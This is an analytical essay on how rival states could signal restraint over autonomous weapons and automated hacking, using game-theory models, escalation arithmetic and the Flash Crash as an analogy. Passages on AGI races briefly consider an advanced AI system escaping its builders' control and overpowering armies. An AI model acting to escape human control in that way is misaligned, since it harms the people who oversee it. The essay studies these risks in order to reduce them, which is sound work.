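# How states could signal restraint to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and automated hacking

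## The arms race, the weapons and the idea of a signal

A signal of restraint is a statement or act by which a state tries to persuade a rival that it will forgo some military advantage if the rival does the same. Governments have exchanged such signals over warships, poison gas and nuclear missiles. Military artificial intelligence (AI) again raises the question of how to signal restraint, especially over weapons that choose their own targets and software that breaks into computer systems by itself.

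Suppose two states fly armed drones over the same stretch of sea. Each government would be content to have an officer approve every strike if the other did the same. But neither can see inside the other's control rooms, and each knows that a force that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. The first government therefore writes software that lets its drones attack on their own, intending to use it only in an emergency. The second learns of the software, thinks the first plans to use it, and writes its own, so both end up with forces that neither wanted.

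Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. Scharre (2021), a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example from the First World War in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining a great military advantage. Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser for the point that arming can sometimes be a good choice even though a rival will arm in response, and that making the rival less secure may also deter it.

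### What a rival can and cannot see

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet A News explained in a report on the Geneva negotiations over such weapons. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes every decision to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

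Military writers describe people's role in an attack in terms of a decision "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after somebody approves that particular attack. With a person on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part between activation and strike. A weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous because nobody approves each attack. The power to stop it may be of little use if the whole exchange lasts a few seconds.

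One system can move between these degrees with no change to its hardware. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Scharre described the air and missile defences of US Navy warships. The crew can switch them to an automated mode, in which the machine detects threats and shoots them down, when missiles may come in too fast and from too many directions for people to respond. Countries have had defences of this sort since at least the 1980s. The launcher and missiles are the same in both modes, so a rival could not learn from a satellite photograph of the ship which mode its crew intends to use. Scharre said more generally that states can count each other's aircraft, ships and tanks but have no good way to compare algorithms short of fighting. A News noted that even after an attack, public information does not always establish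 how far a person took part.

Automated hacking is the use of software that plans and acts with little human direction to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Older malicious software could already spread on its own. The Conficker worm, for example, copied itself from computer to computer and went through several variants while police, intelligence services and companies fought it, but people designed each variant. In automated hacking, the software also does the adapting. Intentions are even harder to judge here because attackers and defenders both start by looking for vulnerabilities. As Scharre remarked in the 80,000 Hours interview, whoever can find a vulnerability knows how to patch it. A government that builds a tool to search its own power grid for weaknesses has also built much of what it would need to attack a neighbour's.

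If a rival cannot observe a state's intentions, the state can still try to show them. According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's most pressing question in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union would go, more than how many missiles were on the island. How far a state will go depends on its resolve, or readiness to fight. Reassurance is the opposite kind of signal, meant to show that a state will not attack or exploit the other side.

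The most obvious way for a state to reassure others is to say that it will show restraint. In a white paper on arms control published in November 2025, the Chinese government said the country "will never seek hegemony or expansion" (Asia News Network, *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*, 2025). The statement may well be sincere, but a government that planned to expand could have published it just as easily, so a reader in Washington or Tokyo learns little from it. Economists and political scientists call such a statement cheap talk because a state can make or break it without penalty. A costly signal is a statement or act with drawbacks that make it less attractive to a state that does not mean it.

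Automation makes signals harder to send as well as to read. When a machine crosses a border, the cause may be an order, a design flaw or a situation that nobody foresaw, so the other side has more trouble inferring the government's intent than it would with a human pilot. Just Security also reports research in which national security experts seemed less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as the accidental shooting-down of an aircraft, than after the same error by an AI-directed system. Part of their motive for escalating was to punish the rival for handing a lethal decision to a machine. If real governments reason the same way, delegating such decisions sends a signal even when nobody intends it.

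### Is there an arms race?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Officials and headline writers have since used the phrase "arms race" freely. Scharre argues that it is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it does not fit the pattern of an arms race. His test comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors. By Wallace's figures, military spending ordinarily grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

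Scharre compared that standard with an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, that the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7 per cent of the total. In late 2025 he put the share at about 1 per cent and told 80,000 Hours that this was "not even a priority", whatever defence leaders said. He sees a contest of adoption, in which the advantage goes to the armed force that works out what to do with the technology. The leading American and Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months apart, but a one-year lead means nothing to the US military if it is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has also stressed how little AI the department has deployed in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and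 a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

The budget request for fiscal year 2027 weakens the spending argument. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes a plan to raise the Defense Autonomous Working Group's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, within a total request 42 per cent larger than the current year's budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion for expanding drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together these two items would make up about 7 per cent of a $1.45 trillion budget. This is far more than the older estimate of 1 per cent, although that estimate counted research rather than drones and data centres.

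It is still not an arms race by Wallace's definition. Much of the drone money would go to things other than autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems, $13.5 billion for logistics and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the funding a one-time investment, and Congress had not granted it by mid-October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), the administration wanted $350 billion through a special budget procedure, and the House had backed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. Wallace's definition also requires a second state to be increasing its spending rapidly. China's announced defence budget rose by 7 per cent in 2026, which Asia Society's *China 5* (2026)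 calls the slowest rise since 2021. American growth would easily pass Wallace's threshold if Congress granted all the money, but Chinese growth, on the official figures, would remain below it.

The people who run the American programme prefer a yardstick other than spending. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, dates the new US strategy to three memoranda of 9 January 2026 and a speech by Hegseth three days later. In the main memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, promises to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven "pace-setting projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technologists are to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision)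 for managing battles, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth writes in the memorandum that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which would shorten the lag that Scharre described. He counts test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers intend.

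China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, prioritises what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, finds that it is the first five-year plan under Xi Jinping to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. He also points out that many items return from plan to plan because earlier reforms disappointed, so the text is better evidence of what the leadership wants than of what the army will have by 2030. He still advises military planners to assume a capable adversary. That is prudent for any one planner, but it produces the security dilemma when planners on both sides do it.

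Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, argues that the United States, China and others are "actively racing". Contrary to Hegseth, he concludes that governments that will not yet commit to a treaty should begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs.

Much of the disagreement is about what "arms race" means. Scharre sees no race in spending but does see a competition to adopt military AI. Hegseth speaks of "the AI arms race" and measures it by deployment speed and days to delivery. Both describe pressure to field systems sooner, so this report uses "AI arms race" to mean that rivals build military AI faster or less carefully than they would if they trusted each other. By this definition, rivals are in an arms race if fear of each other leads them to shorten testing, even if their budgets do not soar.

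### The pressure and the question

Shortened testing has killed people before. Scharre, citing a government investigation, recounts that "schedule pressures" during the development of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow phenomenon. In April 2000 that phenomenon caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign rival set that deadline, which suggests that reassurance could only do so much, because a military that fully trusted its adversary would still have budgets to defend and superiors to please. Rivalry adds to these pressures, but commanders also have reasons to test thoroughly, since they want weapons that work and forces that obey them.

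Some evidence supports the preference for restraint assumed in the imaginary case of the two drone fleets. American officers commonly say that people should stay in the loop, though Scharre told Rodriguez that this is not official US policy. The Chinese officers he has met speak of people "on" or "above" the loop, supervising machines that they do not quite trust. He has not heard them express the eagerness to automate that Washington often attributes to China. But he worries that the Chinese military will accept more risk in testing because it feels it is behind. Even if the officers are honest, what they tell a visiting expert is cheap talk in the strict sense.

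In 2021 Scharre proposed that a state do something more expensive and invest in AI safety research and in staff and facilities for testing, to show others that it values reliable systems under human control. He also said it should stop talking of an "AI arms race", since the phrase encourages others to cut corners. The American memorandum of January 2026 goes against both proposals. It contains no order to take people out of decisions to attack, but in it the Department of War also refers to special initiatives in classified annexes, and a cautious reader in Beijing has to guess what those are.

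Whether a state can relieve this pressure by showing its intentions depends partly on the payoffs, because a government that would race whatever its rival did has no use for reassurance. It also depends on whether a government that prefers restraint can find an act that a government seeking advantage would not want to copy. The rival must be able to check that act, even though the decisive difference may be a software setting.

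## When racing pays and when cooperation can hold

Each of the two governments with drone fleets can hold back, keeping an officer in charge of every strike, or race to let its drones attack on their own. Their choices produce four outcomes. Game theorists give each outcome a letter that stands for its payoff, or how much a government values it.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
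| **The state holds back** | R, mutual restraint | S, restraint against a racer |
| **The state races** | T, racing against a restrained rival | P, mutual racing |

The letters come from "reward", "sucker's payoff", "temptation" and "punishment". The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival faces the same table from its own side. The numbers below are illustrative. Only the order of the four payoffs and the distances between them matter.

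### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a government gets the highest payoff, T, if it races while its rival holds back. The next highest is R, when both hold back, followed by P, when both race, and S, when it holds back while its rival races. Suppose these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the rival holds back, racing brings 5 and restraint 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint 0. Racing is therefore "dominant", meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both governments race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if both had held back.

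Even if the first government knows for certain that its rival will hold back, it still gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. This gain of 2 is larger than the gain of 1 from racing against a rival that is sure to race, so with these numbers trust makes racing slightly more tempting. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributes the difficulty to states in this game having offensive as well as defensive reasons to race. Reassurance can calm a government that races out of fear, but it doesn't remove the advantage of racing while a rival holds back.

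All this assumes that the governments choose only once. In practice they choose again with every budget, and a state that races this year can expect its rival to race next year. Suppose both hold back until somebody races, and both race for ever after that, an arrangement that game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d be the weight that a government puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It depends on the government's patience and on how likely it thinks a next round is. Holding back for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Racing brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good as racing when

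d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, so a government would keep its word if it valued next year's payoff at 60 per cent of this year's, but not if it valued it at 40 per cent.

The formula assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the cheater collects T three times before the punishment begins. The condition becomes d³ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so d must be at least about 0.79. For ten rounds, it must be at least about 0.93. A government with a d of 0.7 would therefore keep a promise if the rival would notice a breach after one round, but with the same intentions would break it if the breach would stay hidden for three.

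Repetition also doesn't help if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for racing in the final round, so both race in it. Since both will race then anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint can survive only if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

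### The Stag Hunt

A Stag Hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If hunters work together to trap a stag, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so R is now the highest payoff, followed by T, P and S.

Let R be 4, T 3, P 2 and S 0, and let q be the probability that the rival will hold back. Restraint brings 4q on average, and racing brings 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means when q is above two thirds. In general the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is one's own best choice, is

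(P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. With these numbers, evidence about the rival's intentions that raised a government's estimate of q from 60 to 70 per cent would change its decision from racing to holding back.

A rival's good intentions are not enough, though. Jervis points out that a hunter who wants the stag may still leave his post because he thinks another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't control his impulses or distrusts somebody else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, study this problem with two kinds of state. Security seekers have the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, while expansionists, which they call "bad" types, always race. Suppose the first government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that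 its rival is an expansionist. Even if every security seeker would hold back, q can be no higher than 60 per cent, so the first government races. A security-seeking rival that trusts the first government completely can still predict this, so it races too. One side's mistrust is therefore enough to make mutual racing the only stable outcome. When mistrust is low on both sides, mutual restraint is also stable, but mutual racing remains so because each side will still race if it expects the other to.

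Governments can get q wrong in either direction. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told the Senate that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Jervis quotes him as an example of a common failure of empathy. A government that thinks everybody knows its arms are defensive will take a rival's complaints and counter-arming as proof of hostility. Sometimes officials don't consider mutual restraint at all. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but left out the possibility that neither would. British governments in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They worried so much about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content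 with its borders, but it helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

When a Stag Hunt is repeated, cooperation can fail in another way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate mistrust, which is doubt about what a rival wants, from misperception, which is a mistaken reading of what it did. The two sides can eventually return to cooperation if both know that a misperception has occurred, but if only one side knows what it thinks it saw, a single mistake can start a long or even permanent spiral of conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts between two security seekers can remain quite likely in the repeated game even when misperceptions are extremely rare. Earlier work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had suggested that they would be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved. Automated hacking seems prone to one-sided misperception. If a government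 traces an intrusion to the wrong country and retaliates, that country sees an unprovoked attack and does not know what it is supposed to have done.

### What turns one game into the other

Whether a race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on whether T is larger than R, which both a state's circumstances and its weapons affect. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add a risk of accidental war whenever anybody races. If this risk lowers each government's payoff by 3 on average, mutual restraint is still worth 3, but T falls to 2, P to −2 and S to −3. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth less than restraint, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of one half. If the risk lowered each side's payoff by less than 2, the game would remain a Prisoner's Dilemma.

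Whether racing pays also depends on who bears the cost of an accident. If the same cost of 3 fell only on the state that races, T would be 2, P −2 and S 0, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. A weapon that mainly endangers the troops who use it fits this case, so commanders would have reason to avoid it even without reassurance from abroad.

A larger first-mover advantage has the opposite effect. It raises T and usually lowers S, because the laggard often loses what the leader gains. The expense of the race lowers P, which makes restraint easier in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. If P fell from 2 to 1, the trust threshold would drop from two thirds to one half. But Jervis warns that if mutual racing becomes the worst outcome while each side still hopes to exploit the other, the game turns into Chicken. In Chicken, a state gives way when it is convinced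 that its rival won't, so each side tries to look as if it will race regardless, and a visible gesture of restraint would invite exploitation.

Jervis thinks the payoff that most strongly drives the security dilemma is S, what a state gets when it cooperates and is exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Raising S from 0 to 1 in the Stag Hunt above also lowers the trust threshold from two thirds to one half. A state that can absorb a betrayal can in effect wait for its rival to move before choosing. Early detection helps for much the same reason, since a state that spots cheating quickly can respond before the cheater's lead does much harm. Jervis also recommends breaking one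 large bargain into many small ones, so that each betrayal does the victim little harm and the cheater little good.

He then identifies two variables that affect the dilemma when states acquire weapons. The first is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. This has a budgetary side (whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack) and a tactical side (whether it is better, with given forces, to strike first or to wait). When defenders have a large advantage, even weapons that look threatening do little harm to a rival's security. The second variable is whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When it can, a state can make itself safer without threatening anybody.

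Governments act on their beliefs about these variables, which may be wrong. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, so before 1914 most European leaders thought that the attacker would win. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and felt pressure to strike first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the combatants had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, which would not have given either side more reason to attack.

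Automated hacking does poorly by these criteria, because defensive and offensive searches for vulnerabilities look alike. Whether defenders have the advantage will depend on whether they can repair vulnerabilities as fast as attackers find them. An automatic missile defence on a warship looks more reassuring, but the ship it protects can sail within reach of other countries. Jervis makes this point about the British navy before the First World War. It had to be strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong was bound to threaten any country with a coast or overseas trade, whatever Britain intended.

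### The dispute over advanced AI

The liveliest argument about which game describes an AI race is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not drones or hacking. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c once AGI arrives, to account for misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The two countries have the same information and assess it in the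 same way.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. Both countries then accelerate when c is 10, whatever they believe about each other, but restraint becomes possible when c is 40. Putting the model's payoffs into the formula for the trust threshold gives (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is one half when c is 40 and one fifth when c is 100.

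Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways for the United States and China to verify each other's commitments. This holds in the Stag Hunt and in repeated games. But in their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, perfect verification would change nothing, because each country would accelerate even if it could see that the other had not.

In the model's terms, Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is a claim that the gain exceeds c. A government that believes this is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least for a single round, and would race even if China proved its good intentions. Chinese officers who don't quite trust their machines may estimate a higher c and see a Stag Hunt. But once they know that Washington will race anyway, racing is their best choice too. Evidence about accidents could then do more to encourage restraint than evidence about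 intentions, because it might raise Washington's estimate of c.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is bound to be very dangerous. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make: such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the builders lost control, a system able to overpower great armies would also threaten the state that built it. The few people in charge of it could also overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman infer that both sides would rather nobody built it, and call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt.

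Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, ordered to fit their description of the game, are 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. The trust threshold is then only one ninth, which explains why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But they do not derive the 10 from anything, and another example in their paper implies a much higher threshold. In that example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it counts Chinese success as no better than losing control. They accept that a government concerned with survival would build. On those figures, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of Chinese restraint was above 90 per cent. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a coup at home, so these have to account for most of the gap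 between 90 per cent and one ninth.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It responds to a claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. In the model, the winner of the race gains as much as the loser loses, but the winner may lose control and bring disaster on both. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a Stag Hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. According to the post, this threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be.

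That is true of the turning point but not of the trust threshold. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the model's threshold is about 44 per cent when losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 62 per cent when losing is three times as bad. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects any arms control agreement in this field to be extremely unstable because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. This fear cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can leave two governments racing in a Stag Hunt. The post also describes a case called Deadlock, in which the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the chance of disaster is very low. Both sides then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to negotiate.

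Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that their model treats the prize and the danger as independent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two are linked because a more powerful system is also more dangerous. But in the RAND model, doubling both the prize and the danger would leave the trust threshold unchanged, so Katzke and Futerman need the danger to grow faster than the prize. Their reason to expect this is that only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system.

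Their premise is open to challenge too. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, winning the race would bring less advantage than either side of the dispute assumes, and a rival would have less reason to attack the project. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are mistaken.

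### From advanced AI to weapons and hacking

Katzke and Futerman do not extend their argument to military drones or automated cyberwarfare. They suggest separate agreements for these because they think a treaty on all AI would be infeasible. Both the prize and the danger are smaller here. A better drone fleet gives its owner a lead that may last only until the rival catches up, and the main shared danger is a war that neither side wanted. The trust threshold depends on the ratio between the prize and the danger, and neither model includes an estimate of the threshold for drones or hacking tools.

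The second half of the RAND study applies better to autonomous weapons and hacking tools. In it, two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from their progress along the way. These technologies have no such finishing line, so only the returns along the way matter. In the model, as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round shrinks towards zero, two countries with a grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as the returns from mutual restraint exceed those from mutual racing. This is a modest requirement, since two countries that have both paid for autonomous fleets and gained no lead over each other may well be worse off than if neither had. Each would still gain by racing alone, though, so this is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether restraint holds depends on how soon a rival notices cheating.

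Violations are harder to detect in autonomous weapons and hacking than in superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. They judge arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where effective monitoring would reveal so much about a country's military and economic secrets that no government would agree to it. Detection will therefore normally be slow, and by the formula above, sustaining restraint then requires patient governments.

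Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable because it would end the uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage disagrees, worrying that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is much weaker for autonomous weapons, because no single event would make clear which capabilities each state has. Brundage's concern applies directly, as the reduced testing of the V-22 Osprey showed.

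Autonomous weapons may be easier to restrain than AGI in one respect, because a state can build them without using them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates these two decisions for nuclear weapons. In its example, building the bomb costs 1 and lets a state take 2 from a rival without one, which makes building a Prisoner's Dilemma. Using the bomb is a Stag Hunt, because each side expects retaliation. The post's payoffs are 0 for mutual restraint, −2 for striking first, −4 for a mutual strike and −5 for waiting to be struck. With these payoffs the trust threshold is only one third, meaning that a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. The writer whom the post answers objects that the two decisions can't be separated for AGI, because building it already amounts to using it.

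A state can have an autonomous weapon with a manual mode without using it autonomously, so two governments that cannot stop each other from building such weapons might still agree on when to switch them to automatic. Having a capability and using it are harder to separate in hacking, because a state that wants to be able to disable a rival's network in wartime may need to break into it beforehand. A crew can also switch a weapon to automatic in moments, and a rival may learn of the change only once missiles have been launched. By then the rival has already suffered S, the loss from holding back while the other side does not, and its threat to race in the next round comes too late to prevent that.

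## How autonomous weapons speed up and widen a conflict

How much a state can lose in the moments after such a switch depends on which steps of an attack still need a person. Before attacking, a force has to notice a possible target, identify it and decide whether to fire. The American colonel John Boyd called this cycle the OODA loop, for "observe, orient, decide, act", and argued that the side that completes it faster has the advantage. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, applies his idea to machines and concludes that it will be hard to persuade states to give up the speed machines offer.

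Automation can save time early in the targeting cycle without removing people from the decision. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how US forces in the war with Iran used the Maven Smart System, software that picks out possible targets in images and other data. An American intelligence official said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the system could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If these figures are comparable, finding targets no longer limited the bombing.

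Later in the cycle, crews wait for permission to fire. Pilots described waits of about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, according to Steckler, who flew for the US Army. Better software can shorten this wait, but only an autonomous weapon removes it, because the wait is the time a person takes to decide. Crews who come under attack may already return fire without the usual clearance. Steckler asks whether an autonomous system could count as acting in "self-defense", and no rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may shoot) yet settle the question. If governments decide that it can, two machines could start exchanging fire under an exception meant for human crews.

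Some systems automate only part of an attack. Many Ukrainian drones have "terminal guidance", which keeps the drone flying towards its target if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because a person has chosen the target, but the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is gone.

### Replies that come before orders

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that people might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars", in which fast autonomous weapons cause inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended.

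Automated replies can escalate a clash sharply before commanders can stop it. Suppose the two drone fleets exchange fire, with a reply every 10 seconds that uses 1.1 times the force of the attack it answers. If the commanders need five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, there will have been 30 replies by then, and the force will have grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. If an officer had to approve each reply and took five minutes to do so, there would have been only one reply in that time and the force would have grown by 10 per cent. After an hour, it would have roughly tripled.

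If each reply uses 0.9 times the force of the last attack, the force falls to about 4 per cent of its original level after 30 replies, and the exchange is practically over before the commanders have understood that it began. Speed amplifies the effect of the rules of engagement, so replying with slightly too much force becomes very dangerous, while replying with slightly too little ends a clash sooner than people could.

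Fighting can also escalate when both sides set their weapons to reply with less force than they receive. If each fleet's sensors overestimate incoming attacks by 20 per cent, a reply meant to be 0.9 times as strong as the last attack is 1.08 times as strong, and after five minutes the force has grown tenfold. Commanders can limit this growth by setting a gentler rule or by stepping in sooner. If each reply were 1.1 times as strong as the last attack, the force would have less than doubled when commanders stepped in after one minute.

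One side's restraint can be enough to keep an exchange from escalating. If one fleet answers each attack with 0.9 times its force and the other answers with 1.1 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.99, so the exchange slowly fades. But the more restrained side takes about a tenth more fire than it returns, which is a small version of S, the payoff for holding back against a rival that does not. Real forces run out of ammunition, and no government writes its rules as a single number, so the example shows only how the speed of replies and the rule for their size work together.

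Interactions between automated systems have already sped up a fall in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices that were already down on the day fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A joint report by the two federal market regulators described how a large investor had started an automated programme to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The programme was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the programme sold faster. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds.

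Nobody designed these programmes to cause a crash. Each followed a rule that looked sensible by itself, and the danger came from how the rules interacted. Autonomous weapons could interact in the same way, but the damage would be harder to limit. An exchange can stop all trading at once, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades, but no authority can halt both sides of a battle or undo the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also eventually attract bargain hunters, whereas casualties give people a reason to retaliate. Battles between physical weapons cannot run as fast as a market, because missiles take minutes to arrive and drones take longer, but attacks on computer networks come closer to that speed.

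### Machines that hold fire

Governments could also use autonomous weapons to make clashes less likely. A sailor who thinks a missile is coming has seconds to decide whether to fire or risk being killed. An unmanned boat has no crew to protect, so its owner can order it to hold fire until it is hit and to report the attack. Programmers can also forbid it to fire across a border or at anything that is turning away, and it won't break those rules out of fear or anger, as a person might.

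The risk of escalation also depends on whether people or machines make the decisions, and which of them are in danger. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports RAND's judgement that escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are in danger. People can then pause before they respond, and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate than a death would. The most dangerous arrangement is for machines to decide while people are in the line of fire.

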